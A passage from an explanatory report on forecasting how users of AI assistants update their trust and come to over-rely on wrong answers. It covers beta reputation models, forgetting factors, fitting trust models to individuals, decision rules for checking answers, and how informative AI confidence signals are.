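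The published score is (r − s)/(r + s + 2), which runs from −1 to 1. Eight good ratings and two bad ones give 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail use a single number because they think most people find it easier to read than a distribution. However, a score of zero can mean either no ratings or an even split, two cases that an opinion in subjective logic keeps separate.

The system also handles partly satisfactory outcomes. Each rating is a pair of numbers, one for satisfaction and one for dissatisfaction, and a half-satisfactory transaction adds 0.5 to each count. Suppose the assistant's eleventh answer is the incomplete one about Ana's driving licence. If she counts it as half right, her totals become 8.5 and 2.5, and her expected accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.73 because the answer was less accurate than she expected. A fully right answer would have raised it to 0.77, and a fully wrong one would have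 lowered it to 0.69.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to ratings of valuable transactions, so that a seller cannot build a reputation on trivial sales. If Ana gave a question about a visa deadline three times the weight of an ordinary question, one wrong deadline would lower her score for the assistant from 0.75 to 0.60.

An answer that Ana never checks should add nothing to either count. Adding half to each would reduce her uncertainty as much as a checked answer does. Suppose she checks four of her ten answers and finds three right and one wrong. If she leaves out the other six, her expected accuracy is 0.67 and her uncertainty is 0.33. If she counts them as right, as she did with the error she missed, her expected accuracy is 0.83 and her uncertainty is 0.17. A forecaster therefore needs to know how users count unchecked answers, which the rules don't determine.

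### Forgetting, and updates to the assistant

Sellers change their behaviour, so Jøsang and Ismail let old ratings fade. Before adding each new outcome, the software multiplies both existing counts by a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1:

$$r_t = \lambda\, r_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad s_t = \lambda\, s_{t-1} + (1 - x_t)$$

Here x is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a value in between for a partly right one. With λ = 1 all outcomes count equally, and with λ = 0 only the latest counts. With λ = 0.9, the latest outcome has weight 1, the one before it 0.9 and the one before that 0.81. These weights add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the user has an effective memory of about ten outcomes. Her uncertainty therefore never falls below 2/(10 + 2), or about 0.167.

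Once the total has reached ten, and with a base rate of 0.5, each answer changes her expected accuracy m by

$$m_t - m_{t-1} = \tfrac{1}{12}(x_t - m_{t-1}) + \tfrac{1}{60}(0.5 - m_{t-1})$$

The first term is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 1/12. The second pulls her estimate back towards the base rate, and this pull doesn't fade. Even if the assistant were always right, her estimate would not rise above 0.92.

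Forgetting matters most when the assistant changes. Jøsang and Ismail consider someone who collects 25 good ratings and then 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the score stays positive until the last bad rating brings it to zero. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, seven bad ratings make it negative.

Updates to an assistant are usually less drastic. The table covers the earlier case of an assistant whose accuracy falls from 90% to 60% after 100 answers. It shows the average accuracy that users expect from the assistant if they see every outcome and start with no evidence and a base rate of 0.5.

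| Answers since the update | No forgetting | Factor 0.98 | Factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The user with a factor of 0.9 adjusts to the update within about twenty answers, but before it she underestimated the assistant by 7 points, and her estimate varied by about 6 points either way. The choice of factor hardly affects predictions while the assistant is stable, but after an update it can determine whether the model predicts that the user will rely heavily on wrong answers or start checking.

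Forgetting helps only if the user notices the new errors. If she notices half of them and counts the rest as successes, then with a forgetting factor of 0.9 her expected accuracy for the assistant will settle at 0.75, when the true figure is 0.60. Her old successes fade, but the errors she misses replace them.

People can miss a decline in an agent's performance even when they are looking for one. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a game-playing agent's moves over five rounds. The agent received an update after each round, and the researchers had warned participants that updates could make it worse. One group then watched the old and new versions side by side on the board they had just corrected. When the new version was worse across a range of boards, this group chose the better version only 42% of the time. A second group, who watched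 the two versions on a board where their scores differed most, chose correctly 73% of the time. The first group may have erred partly because a version that is worse overall can still do well on one board. A user who tests an updated assistant on a few familiar questions faces a similar problem.

An update can also increase overreliance while making the assistant more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) calls an update compatible with a user if the new version is still right wherever the old one was right and the user trusted it. Suppose Ana accepts 60 out of every 100 answers without checking. The old version gets all 60 right and makes 20 errors among the other 40. The new version makes 10 errors, all among the 60. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but Ana now accepts 10 wrong answers without checking, up from none. No forgetting factor would predict this,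 because a single count of successes and failures doesn't record where the errors fall.

### Tests on people

*TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) provides the best test of second-hand evidence. In its experiment, 15 pairs of people searched for threats with two drones, one 90% accurate and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone, rated their trust in it and shared the rating with their partner. After seeing their partner's rating, each person also rated the drone they had not used. The model updates trust using fractions of successes and failures, so a drone that was right at eight of ten locations adds 0.8 of a success and 0.2 of a failure, each multiplied by a weight specific to the person. Evidence from a partner's report is proportional to the difference between the partner's rating and the person's own, multiplied by the person's trust in the partner.

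This model's typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, compared with 0.085 and 0.107 for a model that ignored the partner's reports. Some improvement is expected from two extra parameters, because the researchers measured the errors on the same ratings they had used to fit the model. They also didn't test a version that gave all partners equal weight, so the result is better evidence that people use second-hand reports than that they discount those reports according to how much they trust the partner. In the drone model, a partner who agrees exactly with the user adds no evidence, whereas in Jøsang's subjective logic an agreeing source reduces uncertainty and makes the user's opinion harder to change.

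The evidence on graded outcomes and forgetting is thinner. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* combined the two in a model of trust in a robot arm. Over five test runs, the model's average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for a model that recorded only success or failure and had no forgetting. But the data came from a single participant, and because the models differed in both grading and forgetting, the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

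Other studies of automation suggest that people let old evidence fade. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) found that supervisors' trust was reasonably approximated by a first-order model, in which the effect of past performance decays exponentially, much as it does with a forgetting factor. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), an automated system's reliability went from high to low and back to high. Participants' trust dropped sharply and then rose by less than it had at first. Forgetting could explain this, but so could a heavier weight on failures. Suppose a user sees 20 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 20 more right ones. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the accuracy she expects goes from 0.91 to 0.55 and back up to 0.87. If she forgets nothing but counts each failure two and a half times, it goes from 0.95 to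 0.61 and back up to only 0.75. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by measuring how fully trust recovers. Strong forgetting fits less well with Guo and Yang's finding that most people's trust stabilizes with experience, because the last few outcomes would still noticeably change a forgetful user's trust.

For language-model assistants, there seems to be no published test of whether users update as subjective logic or the beta reputation system prescribes. The nearest is a study in *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026), in which 15 people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks while a hidden researcher made some of its answers flawed. After each answer, participants accepted or rejected it and gave four ratings, which the software converted into an opinion. The resulting trust estimate did not change after 16 of the 25 recorded drops in quality. Participants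 may have missed the flaws, or the conversion may have been too insensitive to register their reaction. The researchers chose the conversion's settings by judgement and did not validate them. They present the results as findings about the software, not its users.

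## Fitting the model to one person

A forecaster can estimate a user's starting belief and her sensitivity to evidence instead of choosing them by judgement. The forecaster can ask her three questions before the assistant has answered anything, or collect ratings while she uses it and find the values that best explain them. Collecting ratings takes longer, but it relies on how she reacted rather than how she expects to react.

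### Asking about imagined outcomes

At the start of each task, Biswas and colleagues asked participants for their accuracy belief. They then asked participants to imagine that the AI's next answer was correct and to estimate how likely the one after it was to be correct. Participants also made this estimate imagining that the next answer was incorrect. The first reply gives the starting belief, and the other two show how far a single outcome would move it.

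Call the three replies p₀, p₊ and p₋. Under the basic Beta-binomial rule with prior strength S, they should satisfy

$$p_+ = \frac{S\,p_0 + 1}{S + 1}, \qquad p_- = \frac{S\,p_0}{S + 1}$$

Solving each equation for S gives two estimates of the same number:

$$S = \frac{1 - p_+}{p_+ - p_0}, \qquad S = \frac{p_-}{p_0 - p_-}$$

Suppose a user replies 0.70, 0.75 and 0.58. The imagined success gives a strength of 0.25/0.05, or 5. The imagined failure gives 0.58/0.12, or about 4.8, which differs from 5 only because of rounding. Her starting belief is therefore Beta(3.5, 1.5). Ana, who starts at Beta(7, 3), would have replied 0.70, 0.73 and 0.64. A quicker way to estimate the strength S is to subtract the third reply from the second, because p₊ − p₋ equals 1/(S + 1) whatever the first reply. A gap of 17 percentage points means a strength of about 5, and a gap of 9 points means about 10.

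Comparing the two estimates of prior strength also shows whether a user's replies are consistent. A user who replies 0.70, 0.72 and 0.40 has a prior strength of 14 according to the imagined success and 1.3 according to the imagined failure, so no single prior fits both. Three replies aren't enough to tell whether she answered carelessly or weights failures more heavily than successes, in which case one failure counts about ten times as much as one success. Replies of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.75 make no sense under any weights, because an imagined success lowers the belief and an imagined failure raises it. If all three replies are 0.70, the implied strength is infinite, but the user may just have left the slider where it was.

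Even sensible-looking replies can fail the check. Someone who thinks in round numbers might say 70% at first, 75% after a success and 65% after a failure. These equal five-point moves imply strengths of 5 and 13, because at 70% a failure should move a rational updater more than twice as far as a success. In Biswas and colleagues' 240-person experiment, only 343 of the 720 sets of replies passed the strictest check, and their later reanalysis assumed a strength of 10 for 216 sets.

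Rounding also limits how well the questions can distinguish one stubborn user from another. With a starting belief of 0.70, the correct replies in whole percentages are 71% and 69% at a strength of 50, and 70% and 69% at a strength of 100. The questions can separate a user who will change her mind within an evening from one who won't, but they give little information about how stubborn the second user is.

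A more serious problem is that people may not react as they imagine they would. In the same experiment, reported beliefs moved only about half as far as people's replies about imagined outcomes implied. A forecaster who relied on those replies would overestimate how quickly users learn from the assistant's errors.

### Working backwards from ratings

The alternative is to try different values and keep those that best match what the user reports. Suppose Ana says 70% before her first question, 73% after a right answer and 67% after a wrong one. The forecaster considers three prior strengths and works out what each would have predicted. Suppose also that earlier users mostly had strong priors, and that people's reports typically differ from their true beliefs by about 3 percentage points. The fit column below shows how probable Ana's two later reports are under each strength, on a scale where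 a perfect match is 1.

| Prior strength | Predicted reports | Fit to Ana's reports | Share of earlier users | Fit × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75%, 64% | 0.53 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 73%, 67% | 0.99 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50 | 71%, 69% | 0.55 | 70% | 0.38 |

If the forecaster used only Ana's reports, they would choose a strength of 10, the value that makes her reports most likely. This is maximum likelihood estimation. If they multiply the likelihood of each strength by the share of earlier users with that strength, the highest product is at 50. Choosing that value is called maximum a posteriori estimation. The forecaster is again using Bayes' rule, this time to learn about the user. Two reports are too few to outweigh what the forecaster knows about other people. If further reports favoured 10 over 50 as strongly as this pair does, two more pairs would be enough to reverse the choice.

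Guo and Yang tested this kind of fitting in 2020 on data from an earlier experiment, in which 39 people each supervised four simulated drones. Participants steered the drones with a joystick and searched their images for threats, but could see only one of the two displays at a time. A detector on the drones reported threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability. After some practice, each person completed 100 trials in about an hour. After every trial, they rated their trust, their confidence and how reliable they thought the drones were. Guo and Yang modelled the trust rating, although the reliability rating is closer to a belief about accuracy.

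Their model describes each person with four numbers: the starting values of a and b, and the weights of a success and a failure. To imitate meeting a new user, they set one participant aside and treated the other 38 as people who had already worked with the drones. The procedure then had four steps:

1. For each of the 38, find the four numbers that make that person's ratings most probable.
2. Use the spread of those numbers across people as a group-level prior. Guo and Yang treated the four numbers as independent, because 38 people are too few to estimate how they vary together.
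3. Give the model the new person's ratings for the first ten trials, and choose the four numbers that best combine those ratings with the group-level prior.
4. Predict the person's trust after each later trial from the drones' successes and failures. After every tenth trial, reveal the person's rating and fit the numbers again.

They repeated this for all 39 people. In symbols, if θ stands for the four numbers and tᵢ for the rating after trial i, the model chooses

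$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \left[ \log P(\theta) + \sum_i \log \mathrm{Beta}(t_i;\, a_i, b_i) \right]$$

The first term is larger for values that were common among the other participants. The sum covers the trials with a known rating and is larger when those ratings fall where the predicted Beta curves are high.

The group-level prior matters most for reactions to errors. With 90% reliability and independent trials, there is a 35% chance that the first ten trials contain no failure. The new person's ratings then give no information about her failure weight, so the model uses the group's most common value. For an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the chance of ten right answers in a row is 60%. A forecaster would have to predict most new users' reactions to their first wrong answer entirely from other people's reactions. Asking new users how they would react to an imagined failure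 could fill this gap if their replies were accurate enough.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Guo and Yang measured the error for each person as the root mean square of the gap between predicted and reported trust on every trial after the first ten. The error averaged 0.072 across people on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 7 points on a 100-point slider. It varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 0.053.

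They compared this with two older models. ARMAV (auto-regressive moving average vector), from 1992, is a time-series model that calculates trust from its previous value, task performance and whether the automation has just failed. OPTIMo, from 2015, treats trust as a hidden state and infers it from the robot's performance and the person's behaviour, such as stepping in to take control. ARMAV's error was 0.101 and OPTIMo's was 0.139. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, a review by Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026), describes the main families these models represent. Deterministic models, such as ARMAV, calculate trust from performance, and probabilistic models, such as OPTIMo, treat trust as one variable in a network of related variables.

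The three models normally use different information, but for this comparison Guo and Yang modified the Beta model's two rivals to use only the drones' performance history. OPTIMo therefore ran without the behavioural evidence it was designed to use. The result is good evidence that the Beta model makes better use of a list of successes and failures. It doesn't show that the Beta model would beat the full version of OPTIMo when a forecaster can also see what the user does, as is often possible with an AI assistant.

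Guo and Yang say the Beta model has the advantage because most people's ratings moved a lot at first and then settled. The Beta model reproduces this pattern, but its rivals update trust by a linear rule, so a failure near the end of the session can move their predictions as much as one near the start. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* criticizes dynamic Bayesian networks, which include OPTIMo, for the same reason.

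If ratings settle, though, the even simpler forecast of repeating the person's last reported rating might do well. Guo and Yang did not include this baseline, so one can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from the updating rule and how much from occasionally seeing the person's actual rating.

Their tests of how often the model needs a rating suggest that the occasional ratings it gets after training matter. The table gives the error for different lengths of training, when the model gets every rating, and for different gaps between the ratings it gets afterwards.

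| Training trials | Gap between later ratings | Later ratings seen before trial 100 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 trials | 44 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 5 trials | 17 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 10 trials | 8 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 25 trials | 3 | 0.085 |
| 5 | 10 trials | 9 | 0.076 |
| 20 | 10 trials | 7 | 0.071 |
| 40 | 10 trials | 5 | 0.068 |

Frequent ratings make the task easier because each one measures the trust that the model has to predict. When ratings are two trials apart, the model only has to update a known value for one or two outcomes, and late in the session an outcome barely changes most people's trust. With a gap of 25 trials, the model needs an accurate estimate of the person's sensitivity, since any error builds up until the next rating.

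Longer training helped less. Going from 10 training trials to 40 lowered the error by only 0.004, and even this may overstate the benefit. The model is scored only on the trials after training, and with 40 training trials those are the last 60, when most people's ratings had already settled.

The setting with a gap of 25 is closest to ordinary use, but it still gives the model more ratings than Ana probably would, with ten in a row and then one every 25 questions. The participants also rated their trust after each of the 100 trials, and Guo and Yang created the gaps by hiding some of those ratings from the model. Rating that often may make people watch the outcomes more closely than Ana would.

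### Three types of user

The forecasts were far off for some people, and four participants reported almost no trust throughout. Guo and Yang therefore used a clustering algorithm to group participants by the model's error for each person and the average logarithm of that person's trust. The logarithm separates people whose ratings stay close to zero from everyone else.

The algorithm produced three groups. A Bayesian decision maker's trust rises and falls with the drones' performance and then stabilizes. An oscillator's trust keeps swinging widely, and the model predicts it badly. A disbeliever's trust stays low however well the drones perform.

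The name "Bayesian decision maker" overstates what the method shows. People are assigned to this group if their trust is fairly high and the model predicts it with little error, so the model's good fit to the group follows from how the group is defined. Someone who rated her trust at 0.80 after each of the 100 trials would also belong to it. The model can fit her ratings almost perfectly with a very strong prior, although they show no sign that she learned anything. She is an important case for forecasting overreliance because she might keep trusting the assistant through a long run of errors.

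Two later studies found the same three groups. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), 45 people searched 100 houses for threats on behalf of a simulated soldier. At each house, a drone recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot took about ten seconds, while the soldier lost five points of health if he met a threat without it. Since a recommendation could be right for safety but wrong for speed, the researchers combined health and time into a single reward, and counted a recommendation as a success if following it earned a higher reward than doing the opposite.

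The model's error in this task was 0.127, compared with 0.072 in the original study, even though it had more help here, with 20 ratings for training and another every five houses. With half as much training and the same gap between later ratings, the original study's error was 0.064. One likely reason for the larger error is that participants didn't always agree with the researchers about what counted as a success. Someone who cared mostly about speed would see some cautious recommendations as failures when the reward formula counted them as successes. Questions to an assistant often involve such trade-offs, so forecasters may do better to expect the larger error.

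Bhat and colleagues also looked for personality differences between the groups. Disbelievers were less extroverted than oscillators and had lower expectations of automation than either other group. Oscillators reported more frustration than Bayesian decision makers. The study split only 45 people into three groups and tested many traits, so these differences need to be confirmed in a larger study.

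*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* studied 130 people using an automated threat detector. It classified 91 as Bayesian decision makers, 25 as disbelievers and 14 as oscillators. All three types appeared at every level of reliability tested, which makes it less likely that they are just reactions to a good or bad machine. A model that used personality and attitudes to predict a person's type was right 70% of the time. Guessing "Bayesian decision maker" for everyone would also have been right 70% of the time (91 of 130), so for now a questionnaire is little help in predicting a user's type.

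The fitted values from the 130-person study show how the model describes the other two types. For disbelievers, it reasonably describes someone who has made up her mind. Their a and b start at about 72 and 335 on average, so predicted trust starts at 0.18. A success adds 0.43 to a, so ten successes in a row would raise trust by less than one percentage point.

The model describes oscillators less well. Their a and b start at about 3.8 and 3.5, and each success adds 0.04 to a while each failure adds 0.07 to b. These weights are tiny for people whose trust is volatile. Ten failures in a row would lower predicted trust only from 0.52 to 0.48. Because the starting total of a and b is low, the Beta curve is wide, and the model treats an oscillator's swings as random scatter around an almost constant level. A forecaster can use it to tell that an oscillator's next rating is hard to predict, but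 not to predict when the oscillator's trust will be high enough to accept a wrong answer.

It is also unclear whether a person's type stays the same across tasks. The drone and detector studies each used one task, while the experiment by Biswas and colleagues used three. In that experiment, a model with no updating best described the reported beliefs of 115 people in at least one task, but only 42 of them in all three. The records were ten trials long, too short to identify a person's updating rule reliably, so some of the inconsistency may be due to misclassification.

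### From rated trust to use of an assistant

Later work extended Guo and Yang's early study to second-hand reports, graded outcomes and forgetting. Vinanzi and colleagues found 101 papers from 2013 to 2023 that proposed a mathematical model of trust for robots or similar agents and tested it in an experiment. They argue that models meant to predict people's behaviour should include factors besides performance, such as how trust recovers after a robot tries to repair it. An assistant that apologizes for the wrong visa date and explains the mistake may keep more of Ana's trust than one that doesn't, but a model that only counts successes and failures would predict the same trust in both.

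Like a high share of correctly predicted decisions, a low average error can hide bad predictions after failures. At 90% reliability, about 9 of the 90 scored trials end in a failure. A model that missed by 4 points after every success and by 20 points after every failure would have an error of 0.074, almost the same as Guo and Yang's. That might be acceptable for their purpose, which is to estimate trust throughout a mission. A forecaster who wants to know whether a user will start checking answers after catching a wrong one needs to look at the failure trials separately.

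The fitting also assumes that the person notices every outcome included in the model's data. If Ana notices only half of the assistant's errors, her trust will not fall after the others, and the fitted parameters will make her appear insensitive to failures. The model will then underestimate her reaction when she does notice one.

Finally, all these errors measure how far a prediction is from a number on a trust scale. The drone study did not test whether the fitted model could predict when people would act on an alert. Bhat and colleagues needed to link trust to behaviour for their drone's planning software, so they assumed that a person follows a recommendation with a probability equal to their trust, and otherwise does the opposite. Under that assumption, someone whose trust is 0.70 has a 70% chance of accepting any recommendation, whether or not it is right and however sure they are of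 their own judgement.

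## From belief to accepting a right or a wrong answer

An updating rule predicts how accurate Ana thinks the assistant is. Forecasting overreliance also requires a decision rule, which turns beliefs into actions. One rule sets the probability of acceptance equal to trust, but it leaves out the user's self-confidence and the effort of checking.

### Comparing the assistant with oneself

In the simplest alternative, Ana relies on the assistant when her accuracy belief p is higher than her self-confidence s. This is her best policy if she only cares about being right. Suppose she ends her evening with p = 0.75. She will accept the assistant's answer about the tax threshold if she gives her own guess a 40% chance of being right, but she will keep her own answer about driving licences if she has read the rules and is 85% sure.

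The comparison still works if she first sees that the assistant disagrees with her. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is then right. If their errors are independent, the probability that the assistant is the one who is right is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+s(1-p)}$$

For the tax question this is 82%. It is above 50% whenever p is greater than s.

The same updating rule can produce very different amounts of overreliance depending on the user's self-confidence, s. Suppose Ana starts at Beta(7, 3), the assistant gives her only wrong answers, and she discovers each error after acting on it. She accepts two wrong answers before switching to her own judgement if s is 0.60, and eight if s is 0.40.

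Older research on automation supports including self-confidence. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which the aid's errors reduced reliance more in a familiar city, where drivers were more confident, than in an unfamiliar one. They also describe people who had more confidence in themselves than in a machine that performed equally well. A forecaster should therefore use the user's own estimate of her ability, even if it is wrong.

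People don't always make the same choice when their beliefs are the same, so many models use a logistic rule, which makes reliance more probable as the assistant's advantage grows:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(p-s)}}$$

The number k sets how consistently the user follows the comparison. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) uses k = 10 in a simulation with a similar rule. (This is not the Biswas who ran the delegation experiment.) With that value and a self-confidence of 0.60, Ana has a 73% chance of accepting the first answer. Her chance of accepting the next answer falls to 59% after one error and 46% after two. Under the simple comparison, she would still accept answers after the first error and stop after the second.

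*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a gradual pattern of this kind. Participants who gave their initial answer the lowest of five confidence ratings adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who gave the highest. Each step up in confidence multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58, after adjusting for whether the person and the AI were right. The analysis was exploratory, and it doesn't establish that each person's chance of adopting the AI's answer falls gradually, because a group of people who each switch abruptly at different confidence levels would produce a similar average.

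### Deciding whether to check

Ana often has another option, which is to check the answer before using it. Let L be the loss from acting on a wrong answer and C the cost of a check. If a check always reveals an error and lets her avoid the loss, it is worth making when

$$(1-p)\,L > C$$

She therefore stops checking when her belief exceeds 1 − C/L. Suppose a wrong visa deadline would waste 60 minutes of her time and a check takes 5. The threshold is 1 − 5/60, or 0.917. At a belief of 0.90, she expects to lose 6 minutes by not checking, so she checks. At 0.95, she expects to lose only 3 minutes, so she accepts the answer.

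If the assistant really is right 95% of the time, she will accept all five wrong answers in every hundred. She will lose 300 minutes to them, but checking all hundred answers would have taken 500.

Under this rule, predicted overreliance jumps from zero to 100% as Ana's belief passes 0.917, so a small error in estimating her belief can reverse the prediction. Guo and Yang's trust forecasts for drone operators were off by about 7 points on average. Underestimating Ana's belief of 0.95 by that much would lead a forecaster to predict that she checks everything, when she actually checks nothing.

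The threshold also depends on what a check achieves and who bears the loss:

| Situation | Minutes a check saves Ana if the answer is wrong | She stops checking above |
|---|---|---|
| A 5-minute check reveals every error | 60 | 0.917 |
| The check takes only 1 minute | 60 | 0.983 |
| The 5-minute check reveals half of the errors | 30 | 0.833 |
| It reveals every error, but she then finds the right answer only 75% of the time | 45 | 0.889 |
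| It reveals every error, but her employer bears 40 of the 60 minutes | 20 | 0.750 |

The last two rows follow the reasoning in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), which models a worker choosing whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. The paper shows that very small differences in checking ability can lead to completely different behaviour. A worker with no bias or false belief may also check less than the employer would like because the employer bears much of the loss, so correcting the worker's estimate of the AI's accuracy would not help.

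A check can also be more or less thorough. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a user who finds errors after an average of 5 minutes of looking. She loses 10 minutes repairing an error she finds and 600 minutes if she misses it. If she knows the assistant's error rate, her best policy is to keep looking until the chance that she has missed an error is about 0.85%. This threshold is the same whether the assistant is wrong 10% or 1% of the time, but she reaches it much sooner with the better assistant.

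As a result, a rising overreliance rate may mean only that the assistant has improved and the user has reasonably become less cautious. When the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, the user accepts about 8.5% of its errors. She accepts 17% of them when the error rate falls to 5%, and 85% when it falls to 1%. Her overreliance rate rises tenfold, but she still accepts fewer than one wrong answer per 100 answers.

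In this model, a user loses more time by underestimating the assistant's error rate than by overestimating it. If the assistant is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time and she thinks its error rate is a tenth of what it is, she saves about 12 minutes per task at first but loses 33.5 minutes overall once she has dealt with the extra errors. If she thinks the error rate is ten times what it is, she loses only 7 minutes.

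Lijo tested the effect of optimism on an AI model that reviewed another model's drafts, not on people. When Lijo told the reviewer that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, up from none. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people rely on an AI more when checking it takes more effort. That evidence supports the direction of the checking rule but not its exact threshold.

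### Overreliance in hindsight and in advance

Suppose Ana and Ben both believe that their assistants are right 95% of the time, and neither checks the answers. Ana's assistant is that accurate, but Ben's is right only 80% of the time. Both accept every wrong answer, so both have an overreliance rate of 100% by the usual definition. But Ana made a reasonable decision, while Ben loses an average of 12 minutes per answer by skipping a 5-minute check.

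Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define overreliance in a way that separates such cases. (This Guo is not the author of the drone studies.) A person's reliance level is how often they follow the AI when the two disagree. The person over-relies if this level is higher than that of a rational decision-maker who has the same information and picks the answer more likely to be right, so accepting a particular wrong answer doesn't count as overreliance in itself.

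They then divide the person's losses into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases.

Suppose Ana and the assistant disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. Sixty are about visas, where the assistant is right 90% of the time. Forty are about her employment contract, which she has read, and the assistant is right on only 25% of those.

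| Policy | Assistant's visa answers accepted | Assistant's contract answers accepted | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational decision-maker | 60 | 0 | 84 |
| Best possible while accepting 70 answers | 60 | 10 | 79 |
| Ana | 50 | 20 | 66 |

Ana over-relies because she accepts 70 answers, while the rational decision-maker accepts 60. She loses only 5 correct answers this way (84 − 79). She loses another 13 (79 − 66) because she trusts the assistant on some contract questions and doubts it on some visa questions. Even the rational decision-maker accepts six wrong answers about visas.

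Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The size of the loss is uncertain because Guo and colleagues had to approximate what a perfectly rational person could have inferred from each question, but a more cautious approximation led to the same conclusion.

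Simply telling people to trust the AI less would also have been the wrong way to improve their accuracy in the used-car experiment, where accepting all the advice would have beaten participants' own choices.

Biswas makes the same distinction with a measure called regret, the amount by which a user's choice falls short of the best choice available beforehand. In the simulations, a low-quality AI on hard tasks produced more overreliance than a high-quality one (0.280 compared with 0.119) but less regret (0.167 compared with 0.441). Regret was lower because users of the low-quality AI were also poor at the tasks themselves, so they had no good alternative to accepting its bad answers.

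The number of accepted wrong answers still matters for safety, because a wrong dose harms a patient even if the doctor's decision was reasonable. But the two measures lead to different remedies. Ben needs a more accurate belief, while Ana needs an easier way to check answers or a sign that a particular answer is doubtful.

### Why predicted acceptance is the same for right and wrong answers

The assistant's track record is the same whether its next answer is right or wrong, and adding a decision rule doesn't help if the user has one accuracy belief for all answers and the same self-confidence, loss and checking cost on every question. Her decision is then a function f of these four numbers, so before any check

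$$P(\text{accept}\mid\text{right}) = P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong}) = f(p, s, L, C)$$

A better updating rule can't remove this limitation, because it would make p more accurate but still apply the same p to right and wrong answers. The two acceptance rates are equal at any given moment, though they can differ over a whole session if errors happen to occur when the user's belief is high.

Lowering the user's belief therefore cannot reduce overreliance without also increasing underreliance. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time and a warning cuts Ana's acceptance rate from 80% to 60%. For every 100 answers, the model predicts that she will accept 2 fewer wrong answers and reject 18 more right ones.

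The model can predict different acceptance rates for right and wrong answers only if it includes something that differs between them, such as the result of a check. If Ana checks 60% of answers and a check reveals 80% of errors, she will accept 52% of the wrong answers and all the right ones, provided checks never raise false alarms.

Self-confidence can also lead users to accept right and wrong answers at different rates, though often they accept wrong answers at the higher rate. Suppose Ana asks an assistant 100 hard questions and 100 easy ones. The assistant is right on 70% of the hard questions and 95% of the easy ones, and her self-confidence is 0.40 on the hard questions and 0.85 on the easy ones. If she believes the assistant's accuracy is 0.825 on every question, she accepts its answers to the hard questions and uses her own for the easy ones. She therefore accepts 30 of its 35 wrong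 answers (86%) but only 70 of its 165 right ones (42%). Huang and colleagues cite evidence that workers do rely more on AI for harder tasks, even where the AI is less accurate.

The assistant's own confidence is a more useful signal, if it tends to be lower when the assistant is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) adapts the simple comparison so that the user accepts an answer when the probability that it is right, given the AI's stated confidence, exceeds her confidence in her own answer. Suppose an assistant is right 66% of the time and states high confidence for 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a confident answer has an 89% chance of being right and an unconfident one has a 33% chance. A user who is 55% sure of her own answer should therefore accept only the confident ones, which means accepting 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong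 ones. Without the signal, she would accept every answer.

They tested the value of this signal on 110 people, who watched coloured dots and judged which colour was most common. Each person saw advice from one of five AIs over 100 trials. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When the AI's confidence was uninformative, people's final answers were right 67% of the time, about as often as if they had followed all of its advice. When it was most informative, they were right 78% of the time. People did equally well with the fifth AI, which was right only 55% of the time but had equally informative confidence.

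### Learning what an AI's confidence means

In that experiment, the AI's confidence was generally higher when it was right, although some AIs gave a much clearer signal than others. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to interpret confidence that is too high, too low or backwards. The 200 participants each completed 50 trials in about nine minutes. In each trial, they watched a one-second animation of moving dots and saw which colour an AI had picked as most common, with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%. They then judged whether the AI was right, and immediately learned the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

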